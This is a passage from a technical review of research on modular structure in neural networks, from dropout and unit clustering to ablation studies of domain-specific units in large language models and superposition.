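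Lange and colleagues relate this to two traditions. Disentanglement researchers want separate features of the world, such as an object's shape and colour, to drive separate units or directions, which is an upstream ideal. Many philosophers and neuroscientists instead hold that what a unit represents depends on its role in causing behaviour, which is a downstream idea. Earlier experiments had found that disentangled networks do not necessarily perform better on new tasks. The mismatch between the clusters suggests one reason, which is that units that respond to separate input features may still have overlapping effects on the output.

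### Why dropout raises the score

Dropout raised the upstream scores most, especially in the first hidden layer. In the deeper networks, it affected upstream scores most in the early layers and downstream scores most in the late layers. Its effect was much weaker in the wider networks.

A higher $Q$ can come from more clusters or from a sharper contrast between them. Since dropout hardly changed the number of clusters, Lange and colleagues concluded that it made the units in each cluster behave almost identically. If dropout switches off one unit during training, another unit in its cluster can still supply the same information to the next layer. Lange and colleagues suggest that the same effect may explain why dropout made the weights more clusterable in the experiments of Filan and colleagues.

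The score alone does not show this. If a layer has two large, equal groups, with similarity $a$ inside them and $b$ between them, $Q$ is about $a/(a+b) - 0.5$. When $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.2, $Q$ is about 0.17. Either doubling $a$ or halving $b$ raises it to about 0.3. Dropout might therefore have made the groups less alike without making the units inside them more alike.

A few months later, Zhang and Xu (2022) provided more direct evidence in *Implicit regularization of dropout* by examining the incoming weights of individual units. They trained networks of 1,000 hidden units under conditions where ordinary training leaves the weights close to their random starting values. With dropout, the weights lined up in a few directions, so many units computed nearly the same thing. In one test, where the correct answers came from a single unit with ten inputs, the weights of the network trained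 with dropout lined up in only two directions. Dropout also reduced the share of distinct units in ResNet-18, a much larger image classifier. Training on only two examples at a time, another source of noise, had no such effect.

Zhang and Xu also explain why copies form. For a network with one output, squared error and dropout in the last hidden layer, the average loss during training equals the ordinary loss plus the term

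$$R = \frac{1-r}{2Kr}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_j v_j^2\,h_j(x_k)^2$$

where $r$ is the probability of keeping a unit, $v_j$ is the weight from unit $j$ to the output, and $K$ is the number of training examples. Suppose that the correct output is 1 for each of two images and the layer has two units. If each unit handles one image, their contributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the squares add up to 2. If both units contribute half of the answer for each image, their contributions are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and the squares add up to 1. In this case dropout favours two copies over a division of labour.

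This term has the same form as the penalty Qian and colleagues used to produce four groups of units, one for each of four unrelated problems. The two findings are compatible. When a task has independent parts, the penalty can discourage mixing them in one unit, while the work on one part may still be spread across several near-identical units. The groups then reflect a real division of the task, but the same penalty also produces near-identical units when the task has only one part.

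Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, describe a case in which dropout makes units less alike instead of making them copies of each other. They derived equations for a network that learns to imitate another network from a stream of fresh examples. When two units learn to imitate one, each unit's weights have a part that matches the target and a part that is noise. Without dropout, the two units pick up similar noise because they always train on the same examples. With dropout, each unit trains alone some of the time, so the noise becomes less similar, and each unit also matches the target less closely. Both changes make the units' weights less alike.

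In another case, Mori and Mignacco gave the network as many units as its target and a small learning rate. With little dropout, each unit eventually learned to imitate one unit of the target, but with heavy dropout, every unit stayed equally aligned with all of the target's units. The heavy-dropout layer is highly redundant, but its $Q$ would be close to zero because every pair of units is equally similar. Whether dropout produces the distinct groups of copies that Lange and colleagues describe therefore depends on the task, the width of the layer and the amount of dropout.

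### Objections

Identical parts are useful when some may fail, but they do not divide labour. A layer of 64 units with four groups of 16 perfect copies, and no similarity between groups, has a $Q$ of 0.75. If each of the 64 units had its own job and every pair were equally similar, however slightly, no grouping could give a $Q$ above zero. In the everyday sense, the second layer is at least as modular as the first. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of dropout has little to do with the ordinary idea of a module, and write that readers should treat $Q$ as "only a quantitative proxy" for modular design.

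Units that work together may also be unlike one another. Pistons and spark plugs do different things, but they belong together because an engine needs both. In the four-unit example, units 1 and 3 carry unrelated information but together produce output 1, so upstream measures separate them. Downstream measures group them, but only because both units are in the same layer and feed the same output. Lange and colleagues clustered each layer separately, so none of the measures links a unit that computes a signal to the unit in the next layer that uses it. They say the method could in principle cover several layers at once.

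Comparing units in pairs can also miss a relationship among three or more. Suppose unit 1 copies input A, unit 2 copies input B, and unit 3 multiplies them, with A and B varying independently around zero. Every pair of units then has a covariance of zero, although units 1 and 2 together determine unit 3 exactly. Input sensitivity also misses the relationship, because the derivative of unit 3 with respect to A is B, which averages zero over the inputs. Lange and colleagues mention this limitation but say there is no clear way to use dependence among whole groups, because the result varies with group size and the measure chosen. They also cite earlier work showing that clustering single dimensions is often enough to find independent groups.

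The null model behind $Q$ comes from graphs in which any two nodes may or may not be connected, but similarities constrain one another. For example, if units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and so do units 2 and 3, then units 1 and 3 must have a correlation of at least 0.62. A table of similarities may therefore look more clustered than a random graph even if the network has no modules. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* also reports that a standard search for the highest $Q$ has limits when the nodes are units of a neural network. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the usual null model may not suit functional similarity and leave a better one to future work. Their untrained networks provide a more relevant comparison, since similarities in a network with random weights are subject to the same constraints.

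Recognising a single digit may not divide into separate subtasks. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that upstream and downstream clusters might agree better in larger networks with more structured tasks. They take some reassurance from their results with wider and deeper networks, but those networks were trained on the same images, so the results do not address the objection. The researchers also did not ablate the clusters to find out what the network would lose.

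They also propose training networks to maximise $Q$ directly, but expect this to be difficult because activity and clusters would reinforce each other, so groups formed by accident early in training could become permanent. They suggest letting each unit belong partly to several clusters until the groups become clear. Their results point to another risk, that a network could reach a high $Q$ simply by duplicating units.

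### Tasks with known modules

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, used tasks whose parts they knew in advance. In one, a network receives two handwritten digits and must name both, so the ideal solution is two separate classifiers. They repeatedly pruned the units that mattered least to the loss, then the smallest weights, retraining the network each time, until it could no longer keep its accuracy. Their method then groups units in the same layer if they can reach mostly the same units in later layers, which measures downstream similarity using only the connections. It merges clusters in neighbouring layers if most of their connections run between them.

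The method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 networks. This shows that unit clustering can recover a real division after heavy pruning. But the task does not distinguish the two families of measures. Each digit has its own inputs and outputs, so both kinds of similarity should give the same groups.

In another task used by Patil and colleagues, the network receives two digits from 0 to 7 and must compute three logical functions of them, so there are two natural groups on the input side and three on the output side. They reliably found the three output modules, and they found the two input modules in deeper networks. They could rarely assign the middle-layer units to either the input or the output modules, and these units often ended up in a single cluster. Patil and colleagues suggest that the networks were not deep enough. Another possibility is that the middle units resemble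 those in the four-unit example, where each unit belongs to one group by its input and to another by its output.

Patil and colleagues also found that their version of $Q$ could not identify a layer in which every unit stands alone or one in which all units belong together. They added a separate test for these cases, which checks whether two units share fewer targets than expected by chance.

They also found that pruning was necessary. In a small task with two independent halves, they measured the strength of the paths between each input and each output by multiplying the sizes of the weights along each path and adding the products. In ordinary networks with two or three hidden layers, the paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were not significantly weaker than the others, but in pruned networks they were. However, the measure ignores signs, so it counts paths that cancel each other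 out. Since the unpruned networks gave the right answers, the measure probably overstates how much unrelated inputs affected their outputs.

### Later uses of the distinction

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists the method of Lange and colleagues as "neuron-graph modularity". It describes the versions that use derivatives as comparing both what a layer represents and what the network does with it. Other researchers still use "functional" for upstream similarity alone. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* does so for its correlation-based score, and uses separate measures to compare how its two groups relate to the outputs.

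In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested a similar distinction in two versions of the language model Gemma 2. They studied features from sparse autoencoders rather than single units. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that represent a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, the researchers identified the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that it most directly promotes. To calculate its input score, they took the tokens that activate the feature most strongly and measured what share of them are on this list. The output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when the researchers strengthen the feature.

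A feature in layer 8 of one model responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it did not make the model write about anything primary, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it led the model to write a sensible sentence about a girl's hair. Few features scored high on both measures. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, while in the last third the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both, so they may do something that neither score measures.

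The distinction also proved useful in practice. On an existing benchmark for steering, which means pushing a model's text towards a chosen subject, features from layer 20 scored 0.29. Keeping only those with output scores of at least 0.1 raised this to 0.55, although asking for the subject in the prompt scored 1.08. This result supports the more general point that what activates part of a network is a poor guide to what that part does. It does not confirm the disagreement between clusters, because Arad and colleagues compared single features with words and did not cluster them.

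Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined downstream effects more closely by removing the same active feature in many different contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the model's outputs. Few features had a consistent effect in a single direction. Features tied to fixed information, such as facts about a person, more often had structured effects, but these usually spread over several directions. Features tied to context-dependent operations mostly had diffuse effects. The downstream measures of Lange and colleagues compare units on each input and then average over all inputs, so in a model like this they could give a single similarity score to two parts that act alike in some contexts and differently in others.

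## From 2023: Searching for modules in large language models

Most of the networks in the earlier sections learned one task or a few. A large language model learns to predict the next token of almost any text, and in doing so it learns grammar, arithmetic, programming and much else, so it has more tasks that could be split among modules. Most searches for modules in these models examine the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention heads of a transformer and process each token separately. Each feed-forward layer contains a hidden layer of thousands of units, and a model with 7 billion parameters (weights and biases) has several hundred thousand such units.

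*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made an early claim that these units form modules. The researchers divided the units of two models, T5 and Switch Transformer, into groups called experts and counted how many of the best units for each function were in each expert. For classification tasks, 12% of T5's experts had significantly more of these units than expected by chance, compared with 0.7% when the researchers grouped the units at random. The experts' functions had largely settled after 15% of training, while those of single units took about 75%. Adding noise to about 3% of T5's experts reduced its performance to the level of guessing. But the researchers had chosen experts that were useful for several tasks, and the noise also harmed tasks they hadn't used to choose the experts. The experiment therefore shows that these experts matter,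 but doesn't show that they have separate functions.

### Grouping units and texts together

Zhang and colleagues decided in advance which functions to look for, whereas Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to discover them. They define a module as a group of units together with a group of texts on which those units are unusually active. They ran 7,000 prompts through Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from seven categories, such as coding, translation and ethics, but the search did not use the category labels.

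For each unit and each text, Yu and colleagues averaged the size of the unit's activation over all tokens. They then rescaled each unit's values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a value $A_{ij}$ of 2 means that unit $i$ is two standard deviations more active on text $j$ than it usually is. If module $k$ consists of the units $U_k$ and the texts $S_k$, the search tries to maximise

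$$\frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_{k}|U_k||S_k|}\;\times\;\frac{K}{\sum_{k}\frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

where $K$ is the number of modules, which the researchers choose. The first factor is the mean activation inside modules. The second is a balance score, which is low if any module is very small. Suppose that the search divides six units and six texts into two modules. Two modules of three units and three texts each have a balance score of 9. If one module has five units and five texts and the other has one of each, the score is only 1.9. Without this factor, the search might put nearly everything into one module and leave the others almost empty.

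The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It holds the texts fixed and moves each unit in turn to whichever module gives the highest score, then holds the units fixed and does the same with the texts. It repeats both steps until nothing moves. No move lowers the score, but the result may not be the best possible division.

To find out whether the modules were informative, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a text's category from the average activation of each module. They tested it on 1,400 other texts, where guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The table gives results for the largest model.

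| Number of modules | Mean activation inside modules | Correct category | Correct category, best rival clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 0.87 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 1.01 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

With ten or more modules, the new method's advantage over other clustering methods is two or three percentage points, so most sensible groupings preserve nearly the same information about categories. Its advantage is much larger on the score it maximises, but none of the other methods is designed to maximise that score. Yu and colleagues also did not run the search on shuffled activations, so it is unclear how high the mean activation would get by chance.

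Another language model named each module after reading the texts that activated it most. The ten-module division had one programming module, while the 20-module division had separate modules for debugging and software systems. But one set of five modules covered instructions to adopt a persona, short direct queries, text in languages other than English, creative writing and programming problems. Several of these categories describe the form of a text rather than an ability.

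Yu and colleagues put every unit into exactly one module, a simplification meant to capture the unit's main function. This assumes that each unit has a main function and that no unit serves the whole model. The balance score adds the assumption that modules are about equally large. In the smallest model, which has 250,880 units, five equal modules would score 70.2 million for balance, and the modules the search found scored 67.5 million. Because the score favors equal modules, their nearly equal sizes reveal little about the model.

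*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) gives direct evidence that some units serve every kind of task. Ji, Chen and colleagues looked for units, including those in the attention layers, that are highly active on prompts of every kind. In a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they found 90, or 0.007% of the total. Switching them off reduced the model's scores to zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems, while switching off 90 random units had little effect. The method of Yu and colleagues would have to assign each of the 90 highly active units to only one module. Its rescaling would also hide how active they are, because it gives every unit the same mean.

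Yu and colleagues did not ablate their modules. The modules reflect only upstream similarity, so the model may not need a module to process the texts that activate it.

### Estimating the effect of every unit

In August 2026, two studies that did include ablation reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) chose units by their estimated effect on the model's answers, using pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".

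The most direct way to measure a unit's effect is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the unit's activation with its value from the other prompt, and measures how much the model's preference between the two answers changes. Each unit needs its own run, and the models in this study have between 1.3 and 2.5 million units. Each unit also has a separate activation at every token, so Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion possible replacements for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

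Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed under that name in 2022, estimates all these effects at once:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx \big(h_i^{\text{original}} - h_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_i}$$

Here $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. Two ordinary runs provide the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find derivatives, provides $\partial M/\partial h_i$ for every unit. If a unit's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the alternative, and the derivative is 0.2, its estimated effect is 0.4. A unit scores highly only if it both responds to the difference between the prompts, which upstream measures capture, and influences the answer, which downstream measures capture.

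The estimate assumes that $M$ changes linearly with the activation. Suppose that $M = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, which levels off when $h$ is large, and that the activation $h$ is 6 on one prompt and 0 on the other. The true effect is about 0.50, but the derivative at 6 is only 0.0025, so the estimate is about 0.015 and a search would miss the unit. Kramár and colleagues found that such flat regions cause errors in practice. They also found errors when a component has opposite effects through different routes and these effects nearly cancel.

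Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated effects with true effects in a small model. The match was fairly weak ($R^2$ = 0.27, where 1 would be perfect), although they measured connections between components rather than single units. The estimates were still good enough to recover most of the parts that earlier researchers had identified by hand.

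*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the error in attribution patching comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the change. If $\delta_i$ is the change in unit $i$, the largest part of the error is usually $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_i^2\,\partial^2 M/\partial h_i^2$, where the second derivative is a diagonal entry of a Hessian. Replacing two units together adds the term $\delta_i\,\delta_j\,\partial^2 M/\partial h_i\partial h_j$, the kind of interaction Lipson proposed to measure. Because attribution patching ranks units one at a time, it can miss units that matter only in combination. Han and colleagues used attribution patching to choose units and then tested their choice by ablation.

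### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The study covers 46 tasks in four domains. The researchers chose these domains because separate networks in the human brain support them. Language tasks involve grammar and word forms, and formal reasoning tasks involve arithmetic, logic and computer code. A physical task might involve judging whether an object floats or sinks, and a social task might involve judging how someone feels after losing a competition. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured brain activity for many of these particular tasks.

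The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of units with the largest positive estimates, or 1,311 to 2,523 units depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of units selected for both divided by the number selected for either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

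An overlap of 12.9% means each task shares about 23% of its selected units with the other, and an overlap of 3.0% means about 6%. Two random selections of this size would share 0.1%. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more units than chance would produce, but two tasks in the same domain still differ in about three quarters of their selected units.

In the ablation test, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of units selected for one task while the model did another task. The new values came from the alternative version of the second task's problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not.

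| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

About two thirds of the pairs in the 25.9-point average come from formal reasoning because it has so many tasks. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in the ablation test was not statistically significant.

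The replacement values also come from a problem with a different answer, so they push the model towards a wrong answer as well as removing information. When Han and colleagues instead set the same units to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 6.2, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 3.7. Losses in other domains were at most 0.7 points, so the effect was still concentrated within each domain. But the models can evidently do most of this reasoning without these units, and the larger losses measure how far wrong values in the units can push the models towards wrong answers.

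Separation is also limited to the most influential units. When the researchers selected the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them.

Han and colleagues then clustered the tasks by their overlap, without using the domain labels, and cut the result into four groups. These groups matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. This is good evidence that the domains correspond to a real pattern, but it doesn't show that four is the natural number of groups, because the researchers fixed that number beforehand.

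### Could the tasks themselves produce the groups?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so the groups might reflect vocabulary. Han and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. It solved 77% of the language pairs but only 3 to 9% of the pairs in the other domains, usually because it preferred the same answer to both versions of a problem. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between them, compared with 4.4 times on average in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant.

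This shows that the procedure does not find four strong groups in every model. However, attribution patching is used to find units that change the answer, and GPT-2's answer rarely changed. The check does not show whether a capable model's units are grouped by reasoning or by topic.

The other check measured the similarity of the prompts directly. The researchers clustered the prompts by meaning using SBERT, a model that represents whole sentences as lists of numbers. These clusters matched the domains with an index of 0.39, well below 0.78. Being in the same domain still predicted overlap after the researchers allowed for similarity between prompts, but the coefficient was 0.14 with SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with cruder measures based on single words. Similar meaning therefore seems to explain only part of the pattern.

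Neither check accounts for the form of the answers. Han and colleagues measured each unit's effect at the last token before the answer, when the model is about to choose a word. Most arithmetic answers are numbers, while grammar answers are different forms of a word. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a template, with two solved examples before the question. Some of the overlap within a domain might therefore come from shared inputs and outputs, as some of the weight sharing did in the experiments of Csordás and colleagues. Comparing tasks from different domains that have the same answers and template would test this.

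### Units for languages but not for subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for modules in three smaller models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They chose units by mean activity. If $M_{d,n}$ is the average size of unit $n$'s activation on texts from domain $d$, the unit's selectivity for that domain is its share of the total:

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

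A unit that is equally active in all four domains has a share of 25% in each. To reach the researchers' threshold of 60%, it has to be 4.5 times as active in one domain as on average in the other three.

The researchers applied this measure to two sets of domains. One consists of academic subjects: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 units in the three models had a selectivity above 60%, and 99% were below 39%. Yet a linear classifier could identify a question's subject from the models' activity with over 85% accuracy. This information is spread over many units, so each subject may have its own combination of units, as other researchers have proposed for syntax and meaning.

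The other set consists of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's units passed the threshold. Before removing any units, Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1% that were most active overall, because removing such units harms every domain, much as Ji and colleagues found, and would hide any selective damage. For each domain, they then set the activations of the 2% of units with the highest selectivity to zero, whether or not those units had passed the threshold. They also subtracted the damage from removing 2% of units at random.

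| Domains | Damage measured as | Average damage to own domain | Average damage to other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | Accuracy lost (points) | 12.1 to 18.1 | 3.1 to 7.6 |
| Languages and code | Rise in loss per token | 1.82 to 3.37 | −0.06 to 0.01 |

A rise of 1.82 in the loss means the probability of the correct next token falls to about 16% of its earlier value, and a rise of 3.37 means it falls to about 3%. The separation was very strong in the 7-billion-parameter model, where removing the Chinese units raised the loss by 8.58 on Chinese and by only 0.013 on English.

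Removing a subject's units did up to 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others, so Armstrong and colleagues overstate the case when they call the results for subjects flat. Part of the damage is general, since removing the units for elementary science harmed every subject.

They also tested mathematical ability, using 150 word problems written in English.

| Units removed | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
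|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Removing the code units lowered the score by 16 to 24 points more than removing random units did, a larger effect than removing the English units had. With only 150 problems, differences of a few points could be chance. In the smallest model, removing random units raised the score, so removing the code units lowered it by 12 points compared with the intact model and 17 compared with random removal. The effect of the code units is still large in all three models. A label based on activity can therefore be too narrow, because the units most active on code help solve problems that contain no code.

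Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate units form only where parts of the training data use different tokens. Chinese and English use different tokens, so training on them tends to adjust different weights, while questions about biology and physics share most of their words. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not train any models, and languages differ from academic subjects in other ways. To test it, researchers could train the same network on two subjects, once with a shared vocabulary and once with separate tokens for each.

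### Why the two studies differ

| | Han and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by | Estimated effect on the answer | Share of mean activity |
| Activity measured at | Last token before the answer | All tokens |
| Units ablated | 0.1% | 2% |
| Ablation | Values from a problem with another answer | Zero |
| Domains | Grammar and three kinds of reasoning | Academic subjects, or languages and code |
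| Parameters | 24 to 123 billion | 1.5 to 7 billion |

The choice of units could explain much of the disagreement. A unit might have an activation of 4 when an object floats, 2 when it sinks and 3 on every question about biology. Its average activity is the same for both subjects, so it isn't selective. But if the model uses it to choose between "floats" and "sinks", it will have a large estimated effect on the physical task and none on biology. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on derivatives might find units that their method misses.

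Grammar is an even clearer case, because every English text requires it. Units that handle subject-verb agreement should be active whether the text is about law or chemistry, so comparing mean activity across topics could never single them out, but comparing activity on "key" and "keys" can.

The domains differ too. Armstrong and colleagues scored every subject with multiple-choice questions, so the answer is always a letter, while the answers in Han and colleagues' study often differ in kind between domains. If the most influential units are partly specialised for kinds of answer, Han and colleagues would find more separation for that reason alone. Academic subjects are also broad. The quantitative one includes both algebra and physics, and a question in any subject may require memory, reasoning or both.

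The number of units removed matters more than whether they are set to zero, since Han and colleagues still found separation when they set units to zero. In their tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within a domain was 4.7 times the loss elsewhere when they ablated the top 1% of units, and 2.6 times when they ablated the top 5%. The ratio for academic subjects, with 2% of units removed, was at most 2.4. These results are closer than the words "flat" and "modular" suggest, although the two measures are not identical, since only Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the damage from random removal.

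Separate units for different kinds of reasoning might also appear only in larger models. The published results cannot rule this out, because every model in one study is larger than all those in the other. But among the models Han and colleagues tested, separation did not consistently increase with size. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them was 3.5 in the smallest model, 5.9 in one of the 32-billion-parameter models and 4.3 in the largest.

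The main findings are compatible, because a model can have a small set of units that mostly affect one kind of answer even if none of its units are active mostly on one subject. The studies also agree about code and mathematics, which share many influential units in the large models and depend on some of the same units in the small ones.

The broader claim that separate units form only where the tokens differ does conflict with Han and colleagues' results. They report separate units for the physical and social tasks, although both are in ordinary English. Their evidence is weakest in these two domains, because of the shared template in one and the non-significant ablation results in the other. Applying both ways of choosing units to the same models and tasks would show how much of the conflict is real.

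### Is modularity a general property of intelligent systems?

Han and colleagues infer that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems if brains and language models, which arise in very different ways, both separate language from several kinds of reasoning. Biologists reason similarly when they treat a trait that evolved separately in distant species, such as wings in bats and birds, as evidence that the trait is useful.

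But the two cases are not independent, because language models learn from text that people wrote, which reflects how people divide up their activities. Programs, arithmetic exercises and stories about people's feelings mostly appear in different documents. A model could pick up these divisions from its data even if another intelligent system would have no use for them. The six models add little independent evidence, since all are transformers trained largely on similar text.

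The researchers also started from divisions already known in the brain. They showed that the models' units fit these divisions better than chance, but didn't compare the divisions with other ways of sorting the same tasks, such as by the form of the answer or the number of steps required. Unlike the brain's networks for these abilities, which occupy particular regions, the models' selected units for different domains mostly lie in the same layers, and two tasks in one domain share only about a quarter of their selected units.

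Their argument about energy is stronger. One explanation for specialised brain regions is that using few neurons for each task saves energy. Training a language model doesn't penalise the number of active units, so if language models' specialisation is of the same kind, it can arise without pressure to save energy. Performance may not be the only cause, though, because developers usually train language models with a penalty on squared weights, and earlier experiments on small networks found that penalties and noise can affect how units group together.

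Han and colleagues suggest that interference is the real cause. If the same units handled several kinds of reasoning, learning one might damage another. Their study does not test this, because it examines models only after training. It also does not show that a capable model needs separate units. GPT-2 lacks both the reasoning abilities and the separation, but it is also far smaller and was trained on different data. In Clune and colleagues' retina task, networks could perform perfectly without modules. Researchers could test the idea by training equally large models on the same text while penalising some of them for using separate units. If the penalised models reasoned just as well, interference could not explain why the others developed separate units.

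## From 2024: Modules that no single unit reveals

Most of the methods described so far treat a module as a set of units. Filan and colleagues group units by their connections, Lange and colleagues by their similarity, and Han and colleagues select them by their effect on an answer. If a network uses every unit for every job, a researcher using any of these methods will conclude that it has no modules. But the network may still keep the jobs separate by using a different combination of the same units for each one.

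### Clusters that only some networks have

This possibility came up in work on recurrent networks that learn many tasks. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) built on a 2019 experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained a single network on 20 related tasks, such as remembering a direction. The units formed clusters, and switching off one cluster impaired performance on the tasks that shared a particular step but not on the others.

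To measure how specialised a unit is, Yang and colleagues compared how much its activity varies between trials of one task and between trials of another. For unit $i$ and tasks A and B, the fractional task variance is

$$\text{FTV}_i = \frac{\text{Var}_A(h_i) - \text{Var}_B(h_i)}{\text{Var}_A(h_i) + \text{Var}_B(h_i)}$$

This is 1 if the unit varies only during task A, −1 if it varies only during task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both.

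The result depended on the function each unit applies to its weighted sum. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, always gives a positive number, while tanh gives a number between −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues repeated the analysis with networks trained on 11 tasks. For two unrelated tasks, 74% of the units in softplus networks scored above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in tanh networks. Yang and colleagues had concluded from the same pattern that tanh networks lack this structure.

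Driscoll and colleagues suggested that tanh networks have clusters that are not aligned with units. They divided 15 tasks into periods, such as seeing a stimulus or remembering it, and measured how much each unit varied in each period. Periods with similar requirements resembled one another in tanh networks much as they did in other networks.

They attribute the difference to interference. To avoid disturbing each other, two jobs should use perpendicular patterns of activity, meaning that multiplying the patterns unit by unit and adding the products gives zero. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though each uses both units. But if no activation can be negative, no product can be negative, so the sum is zero only when no unit is active in both patterns. Networks with positive activations and a penalty on activity therefore tend to give each job its own units, while tanh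 networks can use the same units for different jobs. However, the evidence for hidden clusters in tanh networks was indirect, because the lesion tests Driscoll and colleagues reported used a softplus network.

Driscoll and colleagues also proposed a different kind of module, the dynamical motif, which is a recurring pattern in how activity changes over time. For example, a network can remember a direction by settling into one of a ring of stable states, each representing a direction. Different tasks used the same ring, even in networks almost ten times as large. Csordás and colleagues had found little such reuse, but the tasks here had the same stimulus inputs and outputs, which made sharing more likely in the earlier experiments.

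Reuse also helped the networks learn. In one task, a network had to remember a direction and then respond in the opposite one. Networks that had already learned these two skills in separate tasks could learn the combination quickly, and the researchers only had to train the weights from a single new input that indicated the task. Networks that had not been trained to respond in the opposite direction learned the task much more slowly or not at all.

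### Two jobs in two units

A direction in a layer's activity is a particular mixture of its units, and a subspace is a set of directions. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, so a single unit takes part in many features. We cannot conclude from this sharing whether one job can be removed without removing another.

Suppose that one job needs a number $a$, another needs a number $b$, and a layer of two units stores them as

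$$h_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

The next layer recovers $a$ as $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b$ as $(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$. The table shows what it gets if $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 1.

| Removed | Value received for $a$ | Value received for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Direction that carries $a$ | 0 | 1 |
| Direction that carries $b$ | 3 | 0 |

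Switching off either unit damages both jobs. Subtracting the average of the two activations from each of them removes the direction that carries $a$ but leaves their difference unchanged, and the other job needs only that difference.

Clustering the units would not reveal the two jobs. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently and by the same amount, the units' covariance and output sensitivity score are both zero, so the units would look unrelated even though each does half of both jobs.

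Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the separation visible. When the next step is only a weighted sum, the units' own axes are not special, because rotating the activations and adjusting the outgoing weights to match gives the same outputs. The units' axes do matter where the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Whether two jobs look separate can therefore depend on the coordinates, as it does for Lipson's Hessian.

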